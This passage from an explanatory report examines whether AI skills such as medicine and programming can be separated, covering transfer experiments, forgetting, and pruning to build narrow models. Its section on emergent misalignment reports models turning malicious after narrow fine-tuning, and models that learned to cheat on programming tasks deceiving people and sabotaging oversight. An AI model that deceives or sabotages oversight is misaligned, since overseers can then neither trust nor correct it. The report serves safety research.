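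General gains could produce the same pattern, though. Security work overlaps heavily with programming, so it should benefit more than distant subjects when programming improves. Long tasks also magnify small improvements, so a modest general gain can look like a sudden new skill. If a model completes each step of a ten-step task 80% of the time, it finishes the whole task about 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰). At 90% per step, it finishes about 35% of the time.

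External evaluators can confirm how capable the finished model is, but they can't determine from its performance which part of its training made it capable. To settle the dispute, they would need Anthropic's training records or a second version of the model trained without any security tasks.

Under either explanation, much of the ability came from outside cybersecurity. Direct training works only if a model succeeds often enough at the start to learn from those successes, and Mythos Preview's general programming skill would have made them possible. If direct training was the main cause, however, a developer could leave it out and get a less dangerous model that can still program. Neither explanation implies much about medicine, which shares far less with cybersecurity than programming does.

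### Why correlation doesn't show that abilities are inseparable

Epoch AI describes two possible worlds that would produce nearly the same table of scores. In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability determines how well a model does at tasks that seem unrelated, so developers can only raise that ability, which improves everything. In the "contingent" world, abilities are independent and developers have to work on each one separately, which they do because customers want models that can do many things.

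Two skills can correlate across models even when neither helps the other. Suppose medical skill depends only on spending on medical training, and coding skill only on spending on coding. Three developers have budgets of $100 million, $200 million and $400 million, and each spends half on medicine and half on code. Both skills will rise with budget, so they will correlate almost perfectly. But if a fourth developer spent everything on medicine, its model would be unable to program.

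The data do not include the fourth developer. In the invented table, the correlation between medical and coding scores across models A to D is 0.94. Adding one specialist that scores 80 in medicine and 10 in coding lowers it to −0.22. One model of the kind Microsoft describes could therefore overturn the pattern in a small sample, and such a model may be missing from a real table only because nobody has built it.

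The method also excludes some existing specialist systems. Epoch AI analysed only models with scores on at least eight tests, which is reasonable because a model with two scores adds very little to the analysis. But this leaves out the most successful narrow systems, such as Stockfish and AlphaFold, which are too narrow to take a test written in English.

Epoch AI leans slightly towards the contingent world, because of Claudiness and because developers spend heavily on specialised training data. If skills transferred freely between fields, companies would have less reason to buy exercises for each industry. But the spending is weak evidence, since a company might buy specialised exercises and find that they improve the model everywhere. There are past examples of both worlds. AlphaGo was superhuman at Go and could do nothing else. Early language models were trained only to predict web text,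 yet they overtook specialised programs at many language tasks they hadn't been trained for.

One way to tell whether models have a deep ability or a collection of separately trained skills would be to test them on something so unusual that no developer had trained for it. Only a deep ability should help there. However, outsiders don't know what is in the training data, so they can't be sure that any test is unusual enough.

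The correlations are still useful for choosing among existing models. A company that picks the strongest available model to run its medical software should expect that model to be good at programming too. Microsoft got both skills when it ran MAI-DxO on GPT-5 for the October 2026 study. The tables can't show whether Microsoft could have had the medical skill alone, because they don't include models built to have only that skill. To find out, researchers have to change what a model trains on, keep everything else the same, and measure its other abilities before and after.

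## Experiments on what training in one domain does to others

To find out what medical training does to a model's other abilities, researchers can take one pretrained model, train copies of it on different domains, and test every copy on every domain. If S_ij is the score in domain j of the copy trained on domain i, and S_0j is the original model's score there, the transfer from i to j is

T_ij = S_ij − S_0j.

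Because the copies differ only in their training, a consistent change in coding after medical training must come from the medical training.

A transfer of zero from medical training to coding means that the model can still program as well as it could before. If the original model scores 60 on a coding test, medical training would have to remove most of those 60 points to produce a specialist that is narrow in ability.

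### Training on mathematics alone

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, further trained copies of Qwen3-14B, a pretrained model with 14 billion weights, only on mathematics problems, about 47,000 of them. They fine-tuned one copy to imitate solutions written by a larger Qwen model, keeping only those with the right final answer. They trained another copy with reinforcement learning, rewarding each right final answer.

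| Test | Original | Imitation | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (average of four tests) | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Graduate-level science | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| Programming | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| Medical exam questions | 37.6 | 34.8 | 40.2 |
| Following instructions | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |

The two copies ended up nearly equal at mathematics but very different in other domains. Imitation lowered the model's programming score by about a quarter and its score for following instructions by more than a third. Reinforcement learning on mathematics raised its programming score and slightly raised its score on medical exams.

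Some of these gains probably have little to do with reasoning. A model fresh from pretraining often fails a test because it doesn't give its answer in a usable form, and any training with clear questions and answers can fix that. Both copies jumped from 10.7 to over 65 on a test of planning, and they probably didn't learn that much about planning from mathematics problems.

The methods may differ because reinforcement learning trains the model on text it already tends to write, so the updates mostly make some of its existing habits more frequent. Imitation trains it towards another model's habits, including irrelevant ones. When Huan and colleagues asked for a resignation email, the reply from the copy trained by imitation departed from the original model's preferences at 158 tokens, many of them words like "Wait" and "Alternatively" that belong in a long mathematical solution. The reply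 from the copy trained by reinforcement learning departed at 14. The same difference between the methods appeared across more than 20 existing models, though those also differed in size and data.

### Six domains

Reinforcement learning improves some abilities more than others. In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) used it to train copies of two Qwen2.5 models, with 7 and 32 billion weights. Each copy was trained on 3,000 examples from one of six domains: mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles, questions about tables, and simulation (working out what a program would do without running it).

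Scores in mathematics, code and science rose easily when a copy of the model was trained on a different domain. Scores in logic, simulation and tables each improved substantially only when a copy was trained on examples from that domain. Cheng and colleagues suggest that mathematics, code and science are common in pretraining data, so the model already has skills there that almost any reasoning practice can bring out. The web also contains a lot of medical text, so training on other domains would probably improve scores in medicine too.

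Harder tasks gained less from training in other domains, even in mathematics and code. Training on hard problems could also lower performance elsewhere. A copy of the model trained mainly on hard mathematics problems scored 5.9 points higher on a competition than a copy trained on mathematics of mixed difficulty, but 9.2 points lower on a test of writing simple programs. These results support Reed's view that reaching the highest levels of a skill requires practice in that skill.

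They also show that training can leave some skills undeveloped. Open-Reasoner-Zero, a 32-billion-weight model that others had trained with a focus on mathematics, scored about 0.5% on logic-grid puzzles. Cheng and colleagues' own model, which started from the same base and trained on all six domains, scored 45%. A developer might therefore withhold an ability by leaving out the practice, provided the base model could hardly do the task already, as with these puzzles. This wouldn't work for ordinary programming, which the base model had learned in pretraining.

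The later experiments gave conflicting results on how much training on mathematics improves other skills. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) calculated guaranteed minimum accuracies for models trained on one of four domains. Training on one domain raised the minimum for another in nine of the twelve pairs, and mathematics was the best source. In *Transferability for General Reasoning* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), mathematics was among the worst sources. Training on tables raised the simulation score by 14.6 points, while the same amount of training on mathematics raised it by only 5.0. *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025) found that mathematics helped with puzzles but often made coding worse. The models, tests and training problems all varied, so a developer has to measure the effect of one domain on another for each model.

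*Where and What to Reward?* (May 2026) trained models on ordinary chat requests, using a second model to score the replies. The models improved at mathematics and coding almost as much as if they had trained on mathematics. Chat requests contain little mathematics or coding, so the training probably brought out ability the models already had.

### Training on medicine and testing outside it

Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) included medicine among their tests in *Breaking Barriers*. They compared 18 open models with their versions from before reinforcement learning. In their own experiment, they trained three copies of a model with 1.5 billion weights: one on mathematics, one on code, and one on questions from subjects that depend on broad knowledge.

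Training on mathematics also improved code, but the copies trained on mathematics and code both got worse on a group of knowledge tests covering medicine, law, finance and fact-checking. Huan and colleagues, by contrast, found a small gain in medicine. Hu and colleagues started from a model that had already learned to reason at length, so it had less to gain from learning how to answer a question. The copy trained on knowledge improved at mathematics, stayed about the same at code, and got worse on the knowledge tests. If medicine behaves like that mixture of subjects, medical training would leave a general model still able to program.

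Two experiments trained models directly on medical tasks. *MedCalc-R1* (2026) used reinforcement learning to teach models medical calculation. The models also got better at school mathematics problems and, by a larger margin, at graduate-level science questions. *Reinforcement Learning for Evidence-Seeking Diagnostic Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026) trained models on a single diagnostic task and tested them on MedQA, a medical exam benchmark. With reinforcement learning, a 7-billion-weight model's score went from 53.5 to 52.5 in English and from 82.8 to 82.9 in Chinese. A larger model trained by imitation gained 5.5 points in English and lost 2.6 in Chinese.

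Training on medical calculations improved calculation outside medicine, but training on diagnosis did little for other medical questions. Transfer seems to depend more on the kind of reasoning a task requires than on its subject. This is a problem for a company that wants to confine a model to one subject. Better arithmetic is harmless, but training in clinical planning might likewise improve planning in general. A direct test would measure a model's programming, hacking and persuasion skills before and after extended training in patient care.

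### Why other skills get worse

Transfer and forgetting come from the same process. Each training step changes the weights slightly to reduce the loss, the measure of error, on the current examples. Let g_i be the gradient for domain i, the direction in which its loss rises fastest, and let η be the size of the step. After a step on domain i, the loss on domain j changes by approximately

ΔL_j ≈ −η (g_i · g_j),

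an approximation that Yang and colleagues use to predict which domains will help one another. Suppose a model has only two weights, and the gradients are (3, 1) for medicine, (1, 2) for statistics and (−1, 1) for poetry. With η = 0.01, a step on medicine changes the loss on statistics by −0.01 × (3 + 2) = −0.05, an improvement. It changes the loss on poetry by −0.01 × (−3 + 1) = +0.02. The training procedure looks only at the medical examples, so nothing corrects the damage to poetry, and thousands of such steps can add up to a serious loss.

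In *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), training by imitation reduced scores for general abilities by 33.2 points on average. A developer can't count on such losses to turn a general model into, say, a medical specialist, because they don't necessarily fall on the subjects furthest from the training. When *SAE as a Crystal Ball* (2026) trained an 8-billion-weight Llama model to imitate solutions from a small mathematics set, the model's engineering score fell by about 12% and its physics score by about 6%. Its score in biology, which a developer worried about biological weapons would want to weaken, fell by only 0.4%.

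Forgetting is also largely avoidable. In *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) repeated imitation experiments with different learning rates, which set the size of each step, and different numbers of examples per step. When they trained a model to use software tools, smaller steps on fewer examples reduced the gain in the new skill by about 1 point but preserved 9 more points of the old ones. A model trained on chemistry gained 34.6 points and lost only 1.4 elsewhere. The trade-off was worse for American bar exam questions, with a gain of 23.3 points and a loss of 9.9 elsewhere. Even so, much of the forgetting that Huan and colleagues attribute to imitation may be due to their choice of settings.

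A company selling a medical model will usually want to avoid forgetting, because hospitals need software that follows instructions. *Countering Catastrophic Forgetting of Large Language Models for Better Instruction Following* (2026) describes a remedy that takes little compute. The researchers blended the weights of a clinical model with those of a general Llama model, and the merged model kept the clinical skill while following instructions better. Anyone with the weights of both a medical model that has lost general skills and a related general model could try the same thing.

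A weakened skill can be quick to restore because the knowledge behind it may still be in the network. Joshi and colleagues found that most of the losses came on tests where the model had to write something, such as a program or a solution. Multiple-choice scores in general knowledge and common sense held fairly steady. If training had erased the knowledge, those scores should have fallen too, although Joshi and colleagues say that settling the question would take both kinds of test for the same skill. *The Illusion of Expertise* (2026), a study of models that handle images and text, suggests a possible mechanism, in which narrow training adds the same push towards the domain's vocabulary whatever the input. This masks other knowledge without removing it, so counteracting the push would be enough to recover it. Ordinary forgetting is therefore a poor way to keep a model narrow for long, and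 researchers who want to remove a subject use methods designed to do so.

### Conduct changes too

Training a model in one domain can change its behavior far outside that domain, even when its skills there hardly change. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. The researchers named this effect emergent misalignment.

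Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced this result at OpenAI and extended it to eight kinds of advice, including health, law and car maintenance. For each kind, they trained GPT-4o on 6,000 generated questions with wrong answers. Every set of wrong advice made the model broadly misaligned, while the matching sets of correct advice did not. When asked for ways to make money quickly, the model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting money. Subtly wrong health answers also caused broad misalignment, and a data set in which a quarter of the health answers were wrong caused mild misalignment.

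In *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025) trained a smaller model, a Qwen2.5 with 7 billion weights, on 5,400 medical questions with subtly harmful answers, and then asked it open-ended questions on general topics. Another language model judged about 0.1% of its replies to be misaligned before the training and 19.8% after it. A copy trained on good medical advice gave no misaligned replies. Training on bad legal advice raised the share to 25% and bad security advice raised it to 26%, but insecure code raised it to only 4%.

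Some models react more strongly. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) trained OLMo 3, another 7-billion-weight model, on wrong advice about cars, careers or education. The share of its answers to the test questions that were misaligned then rose from less than 5% to more than 40%. Questions about safety and harm drew the most misaligned answers, along with some about everyday relationships.

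Wang and colleagues looked for a cause inside GPT-4o using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into many features. They compared the features before and after training. One that became more active normally responds to text quoting morally dubious characters. Strengthening this feature in the original GPT-4o made the model misaligned, and weakening it in the misaligned models reduced the bad behaviour. Their explanation is that pretraining teaches a model to imitate many characters, including bad ones. Training on bad medical advice would then make the model more likely to imitate the bad characters, since they are the sort who would give it, and so to behave badly in other ways too.

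These results don't mean that medical training normally makes models malicious. Real medical data is rarely as consistently bad as these sets. But ordinary medical tuning can still weaken a model's safeguards. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) compared medical models with the general models they were built from and found no significant safety benefit overall. The UltraMedical family was consistently safer than its base, but Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe were less safe than theirs.

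The effect may also be less stable than its fame suggests. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that it depended on minor features of the training data. Wang and colleagues had almost eliminated the misalignment caused by insecure code with 35 short steps of training on correct answers, even answers about health, so researchers thought the effect was easy to reverse. In the *Mirage* experiments, however, such quick recovery was largely due to differences in the length of the answers. Once the lengths matched, models could switch repeatedly between good and bad behaviour. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) also found that results vary with the choice of judge, and that the usual score doesn't distinguish a malicious model from one that has become generally less capable.

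### Why the narrow lesson is harder to learn

A model that trains on bad medical advice could learn to give bad medical advice or to give bad advice in general. Both fit the training examples equally well, because every example is medical. The data don't show how the model should behave when someone asks about money.

Anna Soligo, Edward Turner and colleagues investigated why models tend to learn the general lesson. According to Kaczér and colleagues' summary of the work, the general solution needs a smaller change to the weights and is more stable once learned. A pretrained network apparently already has a way to be bad in general, and must add a condition to be bad only in medicine.

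To get the narrow lesson, one can penalise the model for drifting from its original behaviour. The quantity to minimise becomes

L = L_new + λ D_KL,

where L_new is the loss on the new examples, D_KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the model's token probabilities have moved from the original's, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. In Soligo and colleagues' work this suppressed the broad misalignment, but a little further training without the penalty brought it back. They had made the model narrow without making it durably narrow.

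Kaczér and colleagues compared the penalty with a method that changes the data. They mixed 5% ordinary, harmless conversations into the training data, choosing ones that deliberately misaligned models predicted much worse than the original model did. A model with a generally bad character would do worst on these conversations, so training on them discourages the model from developing one. The results for medicine, each from a single run, were as follows:

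| Training | Misaligned on general questions | Misaligned on medical questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Bad medical advice | 19.8% | 51.7% |
| With a penalty on drift | 1.6% | 35.8% |
| With 5% chosen conversations | 1.5% | 52.4% |

In the last row, the model has fully learned the narrow lesson but almost none of the general one. But when Kaczér and colleagues taught the model an invented arithmetic in which the usual symbols had swapped meanings, a model trained with the penalty got none of the simplest swapped problems right, while one trained without it got 30% right. A penalty on change also makes it harder for a model to learn anything that conflicts with what it knew before.

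Data from outside the domain seems to matter most for preserving good behaviour there. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tried various training schedules on narrow data alone and found none that clearly preserved good behaviour elsewhere while teaching the narrow task as well. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), general conversations made up half the training data, and five of six models showed no significant misalignment, including both of those that had been trained on bad medical advice.

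The same problem applies to skills. A set of medical cases doesn't specify whether a model should improve only its reasoning about patients or its reasoning in general. A developer who wants only the first has to add examples or a penalty to specify what should happen outside medicine. The examples and penalties in the experiments above keep the model's outside behaviour as it was, which protects its ability to program as well as its good conduct. A developer would need to train against programming directly to make the model bad at it.

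### Larger models and longer training

Most of these models are small by current standards, but some of the patterns hold across the sizes tested. Cheng and colleagues found much the same transfer at 7 and 32 billion weights, and Joshi and colleagues' conclusions about forgetting held at 14 billion. Betley and colleagues saw emergent misalignment most clearly in GPT-4o, a large model, and later researchers produced it in a model with half a billion weights.

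The training runs were also short. Those in *Where and What to Reward?* each took 20 to 27 processor-hours. Hu and colleagues found that as training on mathematics continued, the gap between the gain in mathematics and the gain elsewhere widened, then levelled off after one pass through the data. The gap was wider for larger models. This is mildly encouraging for specialisation, since it suggests that heavy training in one domain produces gains mostly in that domain. It doesn't suggest that the model would lose what it already knew.

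Training on longer medical tasks could also transfer more to other domains than these experiments indicate. Most of the tests and exercises are single questions with short, checkable answers, whereas managing a patient's treatment for months would give a model practice at planning, persuading and recovering from its own mistakes.

No doctor could reliably grade the answers of a model being trained to surpass the best doctors, and in reinforcement learning, a grader that can't recognise a wrong answer may reward it. When Wang and colleagues deliberately rewarded o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, for inaccurate answers in a single field such as health, law or car maintenance, it became misaligned in other fields too. They also studied a more natural case where models learned to cheat on real programming tasks. Those models did not become broadly malicious, but they deceived people more often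 and were more likely to sabotage oversight.

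## Experiments in building a model with one skill

The training experiments above started from general models, which kept most of their other skills. A developer who wants a model with one skill could instead train a new network on that skill alone, or cut the unwanted parts out of a general model. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark tried both in *On the creation of narrow AI* (2025). They expected narrow systems to be cheaper to run and possibly safer, and wanted to know why such systems are hard to build.

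### A skill that depends on simpler skills

For the first approach, they invented a task in which they could control how skills depend on one another. A network receives a string of ones and zeros (a small version might use 1 0 1 1 0 1) and must output whether certain positions hold an odd or even number of ones. It isn't told which positions count, so it has to learn them.

- Task A counts positions 1 and 4, which hold 1 and 1. The number of ones is even.
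- Task B counts positions 2 and 6, which hold 0 and 1. The number is odd.
- The composite task counts all four positions, which hold three ones. The number is odd.

A few extra digits at the start of the string indicate which task to do. The composite answer follows from the answers to A and B, because an even number plus an odd number is odd. A network that has learned both tasks therefore only has to combine the two answers.

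In the real experiment the strings had 64 digits. Each of four simple tasks used four positions, and the composite task used all sixteen of those positions. Michaud and colleagues trained 40 networks on an equal mix of the five tasks and 40 more on the composite task alone. Of the networks trained on the mix, 27 learned the composite task within two billion examples, typically needing no more than 200 million. None of the networks trained on the composite task alone learned it.

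The composite task is hard to learn directly because it gives no partial credit. A network that tracks fifteen of the sixteen positions gets only half its answers right, so training gives it almost no sign that it is close. There are about 490 trillion ways to choose 16 positions out of 64, but only about 635,000 ways to choose four, so the simple tasks replace one infeasible search with four manageable ones. Networks with two hidden layers also learned the composite task faster than networks with one, even when both had about the same number of weights. A network with two layers can find the simple answers in the first and combine them in the second.

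If medical skill is built up in the same way, a developer who trained a model only on the hardest clinical decisions might fail, however many examples they used. Michaud and colleagues suggest that this effect may partly explain why general models do so well at narrow tasks. But they warn that their task is "fairly contrived" and that the effect may be weaker in real tasks. They note that self-driving cars, for example, do not need to learn from a broad body of text.

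The experiment is also limited evidence for general training, because its "broad" training covered only the composite task and its four components. It shows that a network may need to learn a skill's prerequisites, but not that it needs every subject. The developer of a medical model could in principle include medicine's prerequisites and leave out programming, but nobody has a complete list of those prerequisites, and training on the whole web is an easy way to include nearly all of them.

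### Cutting a small model out of a large one

Even if broad training is necessary, a developer might be able to remove the unneeded abilities afterwards. One method is pruning, which deletes parts of a trained network, such as individual neurons, the small units that make up its layers. Another is distillation, in which a small "student" network learns to imitate a large "teacher". In language models, the student learns to match the probabilities the teacher gives to every possible next token. If the developer uses only medical text, the student is trained to imitate the teacher only on medicine.

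To decide what to prune, Michaud and colleagues gave each neuron a score:

s = |L(network without the neuron) − L(full network)|,

where L is the average loss on the task they wanted to keep. They deleted the neurons with the lowest scores first. This would work perfectly if each skill had its own neurons.

One experiment used pruning on networks that had learned two unrelated families of parity tasks, to try to keep only one family's composite task. Some neurons mattered for both families. Even after the heaviest pruning that the wanted skill could survive, a little further training often brought back part of the unwanted skill too. How entangled the skills were depended on the networks' random initial weights, and in some networks pruning removed the unwanted skill beyond recovery.

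The researchers then found a way to separate the skills before pruning. They trained the network further on the wanted task, but with a penalty added to the loss:

L + λ Σ_g √(Σ_{i∈g} θ_i²),

where g runs over the neurons, the θ_i are the weights belonging to each neuron, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose a skill needs two weights, of size 3 and 4. If both belong to one neuron, the penalty is √(9 + 16) = 5. If they belong to different neurons, it is 3 + 4 = 7. Training therefore tends to concentrate the wanted skill in a few neurons, while weights that don't help with it shrink towards zero. After 10,000 steps, Michaud and colleagues could prune more heavily without losing the wanted skill, and they could no longer recover the unwanted one. This is encouraging evidence for durable narrowness, although the networks were tiny and the attempt at recovery was brief.

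The researchers next compared pruning with distillation on handwritten digits. They started with a network that recognised all ten digits and tried to make a small one that recognised only the even ones, with at least 97% accuracy. For a given size, pruned networks reached that accuracy with fewer training examples than distilled networks or networks trained from scratch. Only pruning worked reliably with fewer than 25 hidden neurons.

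The last test used the one-billion-weight version of Meta's language model Llama 3.2. The researchers pruned it and then trained it on Python code to recover the lost performance. For comparison, they trained other networks on Python from scratch and distilled others from a Llama model with eight billion weights. For a given size and amount of Python data, the pruned models predicted Python best. That result is tentative, since the researchers did not tune the settings for each model. The comparison also doesn't count the general pretraining that the pruned models had already received from Meta, while the others started from random weights. Pruning is a good option for a developer that already has a general model, but someone still has to build that model first.

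Deleting parts at random worked about as well in the end. Random pruning did more damage at first, but the gap closed during recovery training. By the time one carefully pruned model had regained the original's loss of about 1.3, its randomly pruned counterpart had reached 1.301. If Llama kept its knowledge of Python in a separate set of neurons, careful selection should have had a lasting advantage. It did not, so the scores evidently failed to identify such a set.

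Michaud and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that they did not measure what the pruned language models could still do outside Python, or whether the digit networks could still recognise odd numbers. A pruned Llama might have forgotten nearly everything else, or it might still have been able to answer questions about history and medicine. The experiment therefore shows how to make a small model that is good at Python, but not how to make one that is good only at Python. For safety, the less efficient methods could be preferable, because a network that starts from random weights and sees only Python files has had little chance to learn other subjects.

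### Removing experts from larger models

Some language models come already divided into parts. In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer contains many small subnetworks called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token. The output of the experts for an input x is

y = Σ_i g_i E_i(x),

where E_i(x) is the output of expert i and g_i is the weight the router gives it, which is zero for most experts. In spite of the name, developers don't usually assign subjects to the experts. The division of labour emerges in training. A developer can run some medical examples through the model, see which experts contribute most, and delete the rest. The usual motive is to save memory, since a computer has to hold all the experts even though each token uses only a few.

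In *Domain-Specific Pruning of Large Mixture-of-Experts Models with Few-shot Demonstrations*, Dong, Peng and colleagues (2025) pruned DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model with 671 billion weights and 256 experts in each layer, for single domains. They used 25 example problems from a domain to rank the experts and kept the top half. The version pruned for medicine scored 91.7% on American medical licensing questions, compared with 92.7% for the full model.

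For three other domains, they also measured how much ability remained outside the domain. Each column after the first two gives one cut model's scores as percentages.

| Test | Full model | Cut for maths | Cut for coding | Cut for science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 77.1 | 79.2 | 38.0 | 64.6 |
| Programming | 63.3 | 46.1 | 61.1 | 53.6 |
| Graduate-level science | 70.9 | 46.9 | 39.9 | 70.1 |
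| Medical licensing questions | 92.7 | 46.4 | 41.8 | 75.9 |
| Operating a computer | 40.5 | 3.5 | 16.0 | 4.2 |

The cuts made the models narrower. They most weakened the ability to operate a computer, which is one of the skills that matter most for containment. But the model cut for mathematics still solved almost three-quarters as many programming problems as the full model, so it could quite possibly write the password program.

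In another experiment, Dong and colleagues deleted only the experts that ranked in the top half for one domain but not for either of two others. Removing the programming-only experts lowered the programming score from 63.3% to 55.7%. Most of the model's programming skill must therefore depend on experts that it also uses heavily for mathematics or science.

Yamaguchi, Palucha and colleagues (2026) report the sharpest separation between skills in *On the Utility and Factual Reliability of Pruned Mixture-of-Experts Models*. They removed experts from four models and tested the models inside and outside biomedicine. One was GPT-OSS, an OpenAI model with 20 billion weights that anyone can download. With half its experts removed, it kept about 97% of its performance on tasks such as summarising biomedical papers, while its programming score fell from 82% to 1%. The choice of experts mattered, because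 removing the same number at random destroyed most of the biomedical skill and left the programming score at 16% on average.

This is close to the pattern that separability requires, but the cut model was also much worse at following instructions, scoring 26% instead of 75%, so it may have failed some programming tests without having lost the underlying skill. Its medical performance also fell. It kept at most 91% of its performance on multiple-choice medical questions, and its summaries contained more invented claims. Yamaguchi and colleagues found that this kind of unreliability can appear before ordinary scores decline.

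Qwen3.6, another model they tested, lost much less outside biomedicine. The loss also depended on the examples used to rank the experts. When half the experts remained, adding general examples to the biomedical ones raised the model's general score from 0.69 to 0.92 and lowered its score on medical questions only from 0.838 to 0.833. A company could therefore keep most of the model's other skills with very little loss in medical performance.

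### Whether the lost skills come back

Neither of these studies retrained the cut models to see how quickly the missing skills would return. *Half the Experts, All the Code* (Jha, 2026) provides a partial test. Jha, an independent researcher, pruned Qwen3.6 for coding. With half its experts removed, the model solved 89.6% of the problems in one programming test, up from 89.0%, but lost 4.5 points on another. Its perplexity on general chat rose from 5.2 to 12.0, while its perplexity on code barely changed.

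Removing three-quarters of the experts did more damage, raising general perplexity to 30.9. Jha then trained this reduced model for less than three hours, on a single machine, using answers from the original model. The training changed the router and the parts that every token uses, but not the remaining experts. General perplexity fell to 9.4. About 30% of the training examples were general, so the recovery was not purely a side effect of training on code. Still, the model regained much of its ability to predict ordinary text without the deleted experts.

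However, Jha's own results show that perplexity is a poor guide to what a pruned model can do. A version with a random half of its experts predicted code better than the original did, yet its success rate on programming problems was 58 percentage points lower. So the general perplexities of 12.0 before the recovery training and 9.4 after it don't prove that the model lost its other skills or that it regained them. Testing it on medical questions, for example, at both points would have been much more informative.

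The failure of random pruning in Jha's experiment may be compatible with the Llama result, because Jha tested the randomly pruned models without any recovery training. Michaud and colleagues also found that random pruning was worse before recovery training. The two studies also deleted different kinds of parts.

Jha also tried to build a purer specialist by keeping the experts that contributed far more to code than to general text. For each expert, the score was roughly

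S = (contribution to code) / (contribution to general text).

The resulting model solved only a fifth of the problems. Jha's explanation is that selecting experts by this score discards those that contribute heavily to processing every kind of text, including code. A coding model needs those experts, which are also needed for many other tasks. This is good evidence that large language models have entanglement similar to that in the toy networks.

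Deleting individual neurons might separate skills better than deleting whole experts. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) locates specialisation in particular neurons within and across experts. But the study's pruning method keeps one set of neurons for all domains, so it does not produce a narrow model.

### Designing the parts in advance

Developers can try to create separable parts during training instead of looking for them in a finished model. In ordinary mixture-of-experts models, experts often specialise in features of language such as prepositions and punctuation, so they can't be used to separate one subject from another. In *EMO*, Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026) made all the tokens in a document share a limited pool of experts. Most documents are about one subject, so groups of experts formed around subjects such as health or American politics,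 although nobody had labelled the documents.

The full model, with 14 billion weights, performed about as well as an ordinary one. Keeping only the quarter of its experts most relevant to a domain lowered its score in that domain by about one percentage point, and keeping an eighth lowered it by about three. The same cuts lowered an ordinary model's score by ten and fifteen points. A small specialist is therefore much easier to extract from this model than from an ordinary one. But Wang, Bhagia and Min scored the subsets mainly on their own domains, so the results don't show whether the health experts could still do mathematics. One indirect sign that the subsets were narrow is that small ones did worse on a miscellaneous category of questions than models of the same size trained from scratch, which suggests that some general knowledge had stayed in the discarded experts.

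Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025), in *FlexOlmo*, trained parts of a model separately so that organisations could contribute to it without sharing private data. They began with a general model trained on public web pages. For each additional kind of data, such as news, code or mathematics, they trained a separate expert alongside a frozen copy of the general model. A user can combine the experts or leave some out. Without the news expert, the combined model was worse at writing news articles but about as good at unrelated tasks.

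Leaving out an expert is useful for an organisation that wants to withdraw its data, but it does not produce a model with one skill, because the public model always remains. It may not remove the matching skill either. Shi and colleagues tested versions of the public model that were further trained on only one kind of data. The public model scored 1.1% on programming, the model trained on code scored 21.0%, and the model trained on mathematics scored 15.8%. A user who left out the code expert but kept the mathematics expert might therefore keep much of the programming ability.

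The model trained on code did become narrower in its knowledge. Its score on a broad knowledge test fell from 55.9% to 29.5%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, but it was still a poor programmer. *Train Separately, Merge Together* (2026) reports a similar loss of general ability in expert models trained only on their own domains. Mixing in general data prevented this loss. Designers of modular systems tend to treat narrowness in the parts as a defect because they want the parts to work well together.

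*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) uses the same architecture to isolate one dangerous subject, moving hazardous knowledge into experts that a developer can delete. This is a much smaller task than removing every subject except one.

### From these models to superhuman ones

None of the models in these experiments was superhuman in an open-ended domain. The networks that learned the composite parity task had about 25,000 weights, and the Llama model had a billion. DeepSeek-R1 was far larger and one of the strongest open models when Dong and colleagues pruned it, but it is well behind the best models of late 2026. The experiments can show whether a method works at a certain scale, and sometimes why, but not how much breadth a superhuman doctor would need.

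Larger models could be easier or harder to reduce to one skill. Yamaguchi and colleagues found that models with more experts in each layer kept their biomedical skills better when pruned, which suggests that pruning might do less damage to the chosen skill in large models. But Qwen3.6, which had the most experts, also kept far more of its general ability than GPT-OSS did.

The tests inside the domain may also be too easy to show how much ability pruning removes. The methods keep the experts that the model uses most on a small sample of typical problems, 25 in Dong and colleagues' case and 128 in Yamaguchi and colleagues'. An expert that matters in one case out of ten thousand will probably look useless in such a sample. Losing it would hardly affect a licensing exam score, but a superhuman diagnostician would have to do better than the best specialists on rare cases. Pruning that lowers an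 exam score by one point could remove much of what made the full model superhuman.

Pruning and distillation also leave the original general model in existence, so somebody still has to contain it. A laboratory could avoid building a superhuman general model by pruning a weaker one and then training it further in medicine, but the transfer experiments suggest that this training might restore or create skills outside medicine.

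*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a report from an international conference, lists "domain-scoped" systems among its research aims and mentions distillation as a way to make them. The next edition, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, notes some progress in reducing particular hazardous abilities, but adds that such methods are "not always reliable or competitive" in practice.

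Researchers could already run a stronger experiment. They could cut one of the best downloadable models down to medicine, confirm that it still handles rare and difficult cases, and then have a capable team try to teach it programming again, to test whether it stays narrow. The toy networks, whose unwanted skill was simply counting ones and zeros, came closest to passing a test of this kind.

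## Experiments in leaving out or removing a domain

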